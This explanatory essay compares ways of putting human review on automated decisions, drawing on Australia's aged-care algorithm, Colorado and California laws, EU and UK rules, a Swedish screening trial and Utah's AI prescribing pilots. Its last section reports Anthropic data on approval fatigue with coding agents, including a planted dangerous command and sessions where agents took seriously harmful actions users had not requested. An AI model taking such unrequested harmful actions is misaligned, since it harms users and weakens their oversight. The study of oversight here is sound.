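The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He concluded that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the software's decisions, EconoTimes reports. He also criticised how that law was made. In a passage quoted by Orange City Life, he wrote that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them. This undercuts one of the department's defences. It had told assessment organisations that the ban on overrides rested on clear legal guidance, but the guidance interpreted rules that the government itself had designed.

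Anderson said the IAT was a "technological black box" as long as the public had no adequate explanation of how it turned answers into results. An official had written in October 2025 that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible, because regression equations are easy to inspect for anyone who has them, but the public did not have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after the launch. Anderson welcomed this but wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

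He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, on explaining automated decisions and having a body to audit them. The department had made too little use of complaints to detect faults. It had not enforced its contractors' quality-control duties or checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

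The finding about qualifications helps the department's case, because an assessor without the right training is poorly placed to overrule the algorithm. But the algorithm relies on that same assessor's answers and choice of tests, so the department can't trust its results either. An override would work as its supporters hope only if assessors' qualifications were checked first.

Anderson's main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower process for escalating complex cases. Anderson doubted whether that process would be sufficient.

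The report's criticism concerns explanation, supervision and legal design, and its evidence on those points is strong. It did not test whether the algorithm's levels were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, and it doesn't establish that assessors would choose better levels than the software. Anderson himself wanted an independent clinical evaluation. He argues for the override on the narrower ground that a trained person who sees a clearly inappropriate result should have some lawful means of correcting it.

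A Senate committee reached a similar conclusion in an interim report in November 2026. Its 19 recommendations included an immediate change to the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. HeadTopics reports that senators thought the two algorithms often underestimated people's needs. The committee also wanted the department to review co-payments, which range from 5% to 80% of the cost of some services. Ruston took the report as support for her party's position, while Rae defended the government's record, noting that the aged care budget had doubled to A$44 billion since 2022.

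### What each remedy would let a person do

The government announced a strengthened review route for exceptional circumstances on 16 October 2026, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, and expects it to start in January 2027. An assessor who disagrees with the widower's level could refer the case to the department but could not settle it during the visit. The rival proposals differ over who decides and how bad a result must be before it can be changed.

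| Remedy | Who acts | What that person could do for the widower |
|---|---|---|
| Existing correction | Delegate | Request a correction of an error within 42 days |
| Existing reconsideration | Department, at his request | Look again at the decision |
| Editing function | Assessment staff | Change the recorded answers, but not the level directly |
| Government's review route | Department, after a referral | Change the result in exceptional circumstances |
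| Senate bill | Assessor | Raise his level or priority if the tool has underestimated his needs |
| Ombudsman's proposal | Delegate | Replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against his best interests |
| Senate committee's proposal | Clinician | Override the algorithm at the point of assessment |

The bill gives the power to the person who has met the widower and seen how he moves around his kitchen. His daughter can also plead with that person. The Ombudsman's proposal gives the power to a delegate who works from the record, which should make decisions more consistent but may miss details the questionnaire doesn't cover. The Ombudsman's test could also justify lowering a level that was clearly too high, at least if "clinically inappropriate" covers too much help as well as too little. The proposal therefore addresses more of the department's concerns than the bill does.

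The government's route would produce the most consistent results, because a small central team could develop common standards for exceptions. But it would add another wait for people who already queue for an assessment and, if they qualify, again for funding. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. How much the route helps will depend on how the department interprets "exceptional". If it accepts only rare diagnoses, the route will not help someone with a common illness and an unusually difficult home life.

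The released documents contain no costing of a restored override, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose assessors complete 200,000 assessments a year and raise 5% of the results by one level, at an extra A$10,000 per person per year. The additional care for those 10,000 people would cost A$100 million in the first year, or about 0.2% of the aged care budget. The total would grow as more people joined them each year and earlier groups stayed on their higher packages. Raising 20% of results would cost A$400 million in the first year.

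The wages needed to restore human judgement here would be small compared with the potentially large increase in spending on care. The assessor is already in the room, and ten minutes to write down the reasons for each of 10,000 overrides comes to about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Having a second person spend half an hour checking each override would require only three or four more staff. At the benefits office, by contrast, the hours of review were the main expense.

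Nobody has yet measured how often the algorithm is wrong, so it is unclear whether that extra care would be waste or care that people should have received all along. The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could settle the argument by having several experienced clinicians separately assess the same people without seeing the software's result. Comparing the clinicians' assessments with one another would test the department's claim about inconsistency, and comparing them with the algorithm's results would test the claim that it gives people too little.

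## Disputes over laws that require human review

The Australian argument is about one program, while legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to require human review for whole classes of decisions, from loans to dismissals. Their opponents bargain over which software the requirement covers, when review costs too much to be compulsory, when the law starts and who can go to court, but few object to human review in principle. Colorado has answered these questions twice in two years.

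### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and dealt with discrimination by AI in areas such as employment, housing, health care and insurance. Developers and large deployers had to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, assess risks regularly and publish details of how they used AI, according to Westword (2026). If AI contributed to a decision against someone, the deployer had to offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. No appeal was required if it would not be in the person's interest, for example because a delay could endanger their life.

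The 2024 act never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly first postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Assists a decision and could alter it | Is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
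| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Who reviews | Not defined | A trained person with authority to override |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of care and risk assessments | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Correcting violations | A defence for firms that found and fixed their own | 60 days after a notice, until 2030 |
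| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The change in the second row could matter most. A person can almost always look at a file, so "technically feasible" would have excused few companies from offering review. "Commercially reasonable" makes the right depend on cost, and the act doesn't define the phrase. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year, one in ten asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour at $40 an hour. The reviews would cost $40,000 a year, or $20 each. A bank that sells mortgages would struggle to call $20 unreasonable, but a company that makes $15 on a small loan might. The exception may therefore remove review of decisions that are worth little to the company, even when they matter a lot to the applicant.

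The new law is stronger in another respect, because it defines what a reviewer must do. The reviewer has to consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not default to that output. A reviewer who rejects an appeal after glancing at a score would not meet these requirements.

The definition would help the woman with the holiday pay if the law applies to her benefits office. The act covers public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, which leaves some doubt about whether state agencies are included. The act also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but the amount on her payslip is accurate and the software treated it wrongly, so she needs a reviewer who will look at the payslip.

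The act doesn't cover fraud prevention, so a customer whose bank account is frozen by anti-fraud software may have no right to a review under it. Most of its duties don't apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms are treated as complying with the act in their insurance business.

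Enforcement will be modest. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before acting, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An applicant who asks for a review and doesn't get one cannot sue under the act, and the company may pay nothing if it offers the review after the attorney general notifies it.

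### Why consumer groups accepted the weaker law

The 2026 bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to Colorado Politics' *AI's rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026). Its text closely followed a draft by a working group that Polis convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group did not hold all its meetings in public. Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May, less than two weeks before the session ended.

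Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws but was unhappy with the second. Westword reports that he told a Senate committee the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy. He also blamed the Trump administration's opposition to regulating AI. The industry's spending may well have helped to reopen the 2024 law, but it doesn't explain why groups representing patients and workers supported the replacement.

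Businesses had argued that the 2024 law was costly and unworkable. Many in the technology industry feared that companies would avoid Colorado because of it, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. At least one large technology company that moved to Florida had cited the law as a concern. The Chamber's president, Loren Furman, still wanted amendments to the new bill but thought it struck a reasonable balance. Hospitals also supported the bill, arguing that health regulation already protected patients whatever technology a hospital used.

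Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who served on the working group, said that all sides had made concessions and that late changes might upset the compromise. A coalition of unions and civic groups was "cautiously optimistic", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). Its spokesman, Dennis Dougherty, said the draft offered a way to hold companies accountable when AI made important decisions. By then the state had agreed not to enforce the 2024 law for the time being, which gave these groups a practical reason to settle.

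The right to correct violations remained in dispute. Rodriguez called an unlimited right a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and insisted that it expire in 2030, arguing that companies should know how to write a disclosure by then. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist, replied that a start-up founded a few years from now would be as unsure of the rules as today's companies. Westword reports that the working group's draft included a right to correct violations within 90 days, but Colorado Politics reports that the group left the issue out.

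### The lawsuit and the federal government

Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the 2024 law in court before it took effect. In late April 2026, a federal judge blocked its enforcement for 14 days with both sides' agreement. The state attorney general, Phil Weiser, also agreed not to enforce it against xAI in the meantime.

Replacing the law did not end the case. Once Colorado finishes its rules for either the old law or its replacement, xAI has 28 days under the agreement to ask a court to block enforcement. The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, so the request could come around the day the new law takes effect. That date stands unless the challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

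The federal government has other ways to put pressure on states. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what it called excessive state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Mondaq lists other tools: proposed federal legislation, Justice Department lawsuits, and the threat of withholding federal money. Even without a court ruling, this pressure can persuade a state to accept a weaker law, and Rodriguez's explanation of his own bill suggests that it did in Colorado.

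### California's veto and the privacy agency's rules

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work written by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator. Its supporters called it the No Robo Bosses Act. It covered almost every employment decision, from hiring to promotion, and applied to independent contractors as well as employees. In most cases, employers would have had to notify workers before using software for these decisions. They could not have relied solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they relied primarily on it, a person would have had to review the result. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) points out that the bill did not clearly distinguish "solely" from "primarily".

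Opponents asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Steven Choi, a Republican state senator, objected in his *Veto Request* (2025) that it regulated even low-risk software and decisions in which a person already took part. The technology trade group NetChoice (2025) called it vague and hard to comply with.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports. He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings could help an employer reward good workers. He shared McNerney's concern about discipline and dismissal, but wanted to see first how well the California Privacy Protection Agency's new rules worked.

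The agency had narrowed those rules before it finished them. An earlier draft covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision. The final version covers only software that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if someone knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The agency also dropped targeted advertising from the rules. These changes helped halve its estimate of the cost to business.

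The narrower definition gives companies a reason to involve a person, since the rest of the rules don't apply if a manager really makes the decision. But the company initially judges for itself whether the manager does, and a manager's rubber-stamping may look like analysis in the records. The rules also don't protect a worker whose manager considers the evidence but gives the software's score far too much weight. Newsom was therefore relying on rules that left out many of the decisions SB 7 would have covered.

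### How SB 947 shrank before it passed

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which dropped coverage of job applicants and the requirement for notices before use. In other ways, the first version of SB 947 was stricter than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It required a reviewer to conduct an independent investigation whenever software assisted in a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) records an employers' coalition's objection that this requirement applied equally whether the software accounted for 1% or 99% of the decision.

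By June the bill required an investigation only when an employer relied primarily on the software. Its supporters made other concessions too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They removed workers' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They dropped coverage of independent contractors and of "deactivation", the gig companies' term for cutting off a worker's account. They also replaced employees' right to a copy of the data behind a decision with a right to a description of that data.

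The final law takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on software output to discipline or dismiss someone must first have a person corroborate that output. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employee must receive a notice that names a person to contact. Employers face a penalty of $500 per violation. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement.

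Corroboration may be much easier than an investigation. The reviewer can use the information underlying the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage would see the mistake, but one who checked only that the system had logged three dangerous incidents might confirm the penalty.

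The cuts also excluded many of the people whose stories had supported the bill. The unions had described Amazon Flex drivers, independent contractors whom an app can dismiss for late deliveries, and nurses whose pay an app sets. Another common example was Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer whose manager was laid off before renewing Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system disabled his pass and accounts, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company discovered why. But the bill covered only software based on statistics, data analytics or AI, and excluded tools that control access to buildings and accounts, so a system that simply acted on a missing renewal might not qualify.

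Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had told him his decisions on a package of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Unions won seven of the nine, and Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. SB 947's supporters had also addressed several of his objections to SB 7, so it is hard to tell how much a possible presidential run influenced his decision to sign it.

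Another bill that year, SB 1248, would have stopped California agencies from using software as the sole basis for refusing public benefits or professional licences. It would have given people refused benefits a different form of the right to human corroboration that Californians will have when their employers rely on software to dismiss them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), the bill failed in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost the state.

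### Delay in the European Union and a new default in Britain

The European Union has kept the AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems but postponed it, along with the Act's other duties for those systems. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

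Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready, and companies can't reliably design systems to meet unfinished standards. Meanwhile, an office the size of the imaginary one, which refuses 20,000 claims a year, will refuse about 27,000 during the extra 16 months. Some of those claimants can still ask for human intervention under older data protection law, but the AI Act does not yet require the office to organise oversight before anyone complains.

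British data protection law used to forbid fully automated decisions with a significant effect on someone, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions on most legal grounds, provided that organisations tell people about them and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

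The change makes little difference to a benefits office, because legislation could already authorise its automated decisions. It matters more to private companies, which can now automate a decision without meeting one of the three exceptions to the old ban. The ban also gave companies a reason to add a token human sign-off, so that a decision no longer counted as fully automated. They have less reason to do that now that they can automate openly and offer review afterwards. However, the new law relies more on the affected person to understand the decision and ask for a review.

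### The case against compulsory review

Opponents of these laws object first to the cost. California's cities and counties argued that small departments would struggle with requests for data, and that collective agreements already let public employees appeal. Employers warned that small mistakes would lead to expensive lawsuits and that disclosing evidence would expose confidential witnesses. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought SB 947 would probably cost the state's Department of Industrial Relations millions of dollars a year, based on the department's estimates for similar bills. The department had not yet estimated the cost of this one, and the committee made its estimate before the bill was last amended.

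The burden of review depends on how an organisation uses software. At three hours per review, an employer with 1,000 staff that disciplines 50 of them a year mainly because of a software score would need 150 hours, a tenth of one full-time job. A delivery platform that deactivates 10,000 couriers a year would need 30,000 hours, or 20 full-time reviewers. This helps to explain why gig companies fought to keep contractors out of the bill. The amendment excluding contractors removed much of the potential cost along with the protection.

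Uber and Lyft also argued that compulsory review would endanger passengers. If several passengers report that a driver seems drunk, a platform should cut off his account within minutes rather than wait for an investigation. A legislature could meet this objection by allowing a short suspension while someone investigates. Colorado's right to review applies only after an adverse decision, so it would not delay the suspension or slow down approvals.

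The complaint about conflicting rules is harder to answer. Suppose software recommends dismissing an employee, and her manager agrees after reading her file but gives the recommendation slightly less weight than his own judgement. Colorado's act covers the decision because the software was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome. SB 947 probably doesn't, because the manager did not rely primarily on the software. The California privacy rules don't cover it if he had real authority and analysed the evidence. A company operating in both states would need legal advice on all three tests to determine its duties to one employee.

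Such a company could follow the strictest rule everywhere, though some of its reviews would then be unnecessary. SB 947 also reduces duplication within California, because an employer that sends the notices it requires does not have to send substantially similar ones under most other state laws. A single national standard would be simpler still, but Congress has not passed one. Striking down the state laws without one would leave many workers and applicants with no right to review.

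A more troubling objection is that human reviewers may make decisions worse. The employers' coalition argued that SB 947 would discourage companies from developing tools that could help reduce human bias. The benefits office's figures also showed that if software is accurate enough, checking every decision can add more errors than it removes. A law that requires such checks could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect.

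Reviewing decisions only on request gives much better results than reviewing everyone, because people who challenge a decision are more likely to have been wronged than claimants in general. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 refused claimants ask for a review, and 600 of them were wrongly refused. Officers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions would correct 360 refusals and overturn 14 that were justified. However, this approach does not help the wrongly refused claimants who never ask for a review.

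Some workplace software is also far less accurate than the objection assumes. The Assembly privacy committee cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who got consistently high scores from a hiring tool while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. Researchers raised candidates' scores on similar tools by adding glasses or a fuller bookshelf to the video. A human reviewer would be unlikely to do worse than these tools. Colorado's act covers job applicants, but SB 947 doesn't, and the privacy agency's rules would cover an applicant in California only if the employer left the decision entirely to the software.

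## Where in the process a person should sit

Colorado's right to request a review brings in a person after a refusal has taken effect. Officers at the benefits office could also approve the software before the office adopts it, check every decision or only the doubtful ones, hear appeals, or audit a random sample of decisions.

To compare these positions, suppose the software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and each of those 2,000 errors costs a claimant money. The other rates are assumptions too. Officers catch 50% of errors when they check every claim. A flag picks out 10% of claims, which contain 60% of the errors, and officers catch 70% of the errors in those claims. Of the people wronged, 5% appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Auditors recheck 1,000 random claims and recognise every error in them.

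### Five positions and 2,000 errors

| Position | Claims people examine | Errors corrected | What it misses |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Approval before adoption | Test cases only | None, but it prevents some | Situations nobody tested, and later changes |
| Review of every decision | 100,000 | 1,000 | Errors that officers overlook |
| Review of flagged cases | 10,000 | 840 | Errors in claims without a flag |
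| Appeal | Disputed claims only | 80 | People who don't appeal |
| Audit of a random sample | 1,000 | About 20 | Most individual errors |

Checking every claim corrects the most errors, and it suits anyone who believes software should never decide such matters alone. It also catches errors that nobody predicted and errors that claimants would never complain about. But 49 of every 50 results are correct, so officers have little to keep them alert. They may also miss a pattern. If the holiday-pay mistake causes 300 of the 2,000 errors, each of the 13 officers needed for full review would see it about twice a month, and could correct it every time without asking why it keeps happening.

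Flagging, the approach that worked best in Agarwal and colleagues' data, takes a tenth of the hours and produces 84% as many corrections. About one flagged claim in eight contains an error, which is why a higher catch rate is assumed. The result depends heavily on how well the flag picks out errors. A flag for incomes close to the limit would pick out the woman with the holiday pay, whose assessed income is only slightly too high. A flag for disagreements between the form and the employer's records would miss her, because both contain the same figure. If the flag did no better than chance, the 10,000 flagged claims would contain only 200 errors, and officers would correct 140 of them.

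British and Colorado law both rely on review at the affected person's request, and many businesses prefer it because they pay only for disputed cases. Its weakness is that few people use it. At an 80% success rate, 1,050 of the 2,000 wronged claimants would have to appeal to correct as many errors as flagging does. The success rate can also mislead managers, because it covers only the people who appealed.

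An audit of 1,000 claims corrects very few errors, but it estimates the error rate to within about one percentage point, which puts the total between 1,100 and 2,900 errors a year. Checks at the other positions don't measure how much the office gets wrong. The sample would probably include about three holiday-pay errors, enough for an alert auditor to look for a common cause, but there is a 5% chance it would include none. If a mistake affected only 30 people a year, the sample would miss it about three times in four.

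The office can put people at more than one point in the process. If it reviews flagged claims, 1,160 errors remain, and appeals at the assumed rates would correct about 46 of them. It could also audit 1,000 of the 90,000 unflagged claims, expecting to find about nine errors. If auditors found 30, the office would know that its flag was missing many more errors than it had assumed.

### Green's proposal to decide before adoption

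Testing the software on a one-off payment before adopting it could have prevented all 300 holiday-pay errors, in that year and every later year. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that checks before adoption should be the main safeguard, and that the public should have a say in them.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, but none requires an agency to test beforehand whether people can oversee the software effectively. Green concluded from the research that they usually can't. He also objected that a human overseer gives senior officials someone to blame. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the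 system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use such a system most responsible.

Under his proposal, an agency first has to justify the software in writing. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the software. Trusting it requires rigorous tests on the specific task and openness about the code and training data, with a higher standard where errors do more harm.

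Comparing a claimant's income with a legal limit needs little discretion, so trustworthy software could do most of it, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an emergency payment needs a lot of discretion, so by default he would have a person decide, and would use software only where rigorous research shows that it helps. If the software is also untrustworthy, he would not use it at all.

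An agency that wants people and software to share a decision must also test them together. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will do the job. The benefits office could give officers old claims with known answers and compare their decisions with and without the software. If officers didn't improve the results, the office could not cite their presence as a safeguard.

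The agency then publishes its case and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the procedure they use to make regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded.

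The main objection is that a system changes after it is approved. The law changes, as it did for Australia's jobseeker penalties. Developers update the software, as they did with the aged care tool, and staff start using it differently. Green accepts part of this objection. He cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores shifts over time, and he wants every agency to plan how it will monitor how staff respond to the software, including when they override it. But monitoring only detects changes, so someone must also have a duty to act on them, for example through a rule that approval lapses whenever the agency makes a major change to the software.

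Tests may also cover too little at the start. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, because developers build agents to adapt to new situations. Testing a sequence of steps also costs much more than testing a single answer. A benefits calculation is easier to test because the statute limits what it should do, but testers still have to think of the holiday payment.

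Political approval can also fail when officials leave out important details. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after officials had removed references to income averaging from the proposal. Publication might have exposed the omission, which is a good reason for Green's second stage. But if the new software is more accurate than the officers, people would keep suffering from the officers' mistakes while the agency ran experiments and held meetings.

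### One radiologist or two

MASAI, a large trial in Sweden, offers much better evidence on where to use people than the invented rates for the benefits office. In standard breast screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial used AI to decide which scans needed both. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

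The software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out at 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a 45% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a measured reduction of 44%.

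The most important result was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A method that misses more dangerous cancers should have a higher rate. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading (82 cases) and 1.76 with standard reading (93 cases). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than the standard one. The AI-supported rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so even the upper end was within the limit. Because that range includes increases as well as reductions, the result doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

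Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Some cancers found in screening would never have caused harm, so interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, matter more than the extra detections.

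In this trial, moving human effort towards the riskiest scans cut the reading by nearly half without making screening less safe. At least one person still read every scan, so Gommers and colleagues did not test what happens when nobody reads the low-risk ones. The trial also combined risk scores with marks on the images, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). That supports removing the human reader from some scans, at least as far as detection is concerned.

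Hospitals also learn about many of the cancers they miss because the patients come back with symptoms, but a wrongly refused claimant may give up. A benefits office that copied the Swedish design would therefore need to audit unflagged claims to find missed errors, just as the trial used interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, to find missed cases.

### Utah's review in stages

Utah's acne pilot changes where physicians sit in the process as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been allowed to prescribe eight creams and gels to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses a treatment.

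HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app in Utah whose prescriptions are reviewed by physicians in three stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies two independent physicians for the first stage.

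The company can move to the next stage only after it has reached the required number of patients and physicians have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions. The software must also not have missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse or refer the patient. The company must report a severe reaction or critical failure within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a physician for approval. Patients can ask for a physician at any time.

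The move from the first stage to the second matters most to patients. Once physicians review prescriptions weekly, a patient may have used the wrong cream for several days before anyone notices. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the risk is low because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That is a good argument for reviewing acne creams later, but it is weak for drugs whose first wrong dose could do lasting damage. The Utah Office of AI Policy is likewise less willing to allow pilots where harm would be harder to undo, and it has so far excluded controlled substances from all of them.

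A hundred patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the app made a dangerous choice for one patient in 500, physicians would have an 82% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 500. The agreement rate is also imprecise. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Once physicians check only 10% of cases, they would see, on average, one in ten of the app's mistakes.

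Other Utah pilots set stricter tests. In Legion Health's pilot, which renews existing prescriptions, physicians check 250 requests beforehand and must agree with more than 98%, then check 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state also tightened the rules for Doctronic, which ran its first renewal pilot. Doctronic could originally move to checks afterwards once it had handled 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. A good record with blood pressure tablets therefore no longer counts towards relaxing the checks on other groups.

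Physicians have objected to the staged approach. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Office of AI Policy answered in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was true of the first stage, but the board was concerned about later stages, when the AI could work without that approval. The state refused to suspend the pilot, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla consulted the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board selected oversees the reviews. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, still thinks AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own and doubts it can meet the standard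 required of humans.

The staged model also depends on the assumption that agreement with physicians shows the AI is right. The State of Utah reported that, in early results from the Doctronic pilot, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may find it easier to agree than to start again. Having some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would be a stronger test.

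### Approving what an AI agent does

A person can oversee the same machine at different points in its process. Baum and Laux give the example of an autonomous car that waits for its driver to confirm a lane change, chooses a route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings in advance. People who use AI agents can similarly approve each action, watch the agent and step in, or set limits before it starts.

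Approving each action soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent that takes 40 actions to prepare each claim, such as opening a file or emailing an employer. With 400 claims a day, officers would receive 16,000 requests for approval. Spending ten seconds on each would take 44 hours a day, the work of more than seven officers, and ten seconds isn't long enough to examine much.

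Software developers already face a smaller version of this problem. Coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

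An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. During each tester's session with the agent, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

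The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic made the check the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

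People probably do better at work than they did in the experiment, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. Anthropic also benefits when its agent can run for longer without interruption. But its data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment's result. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

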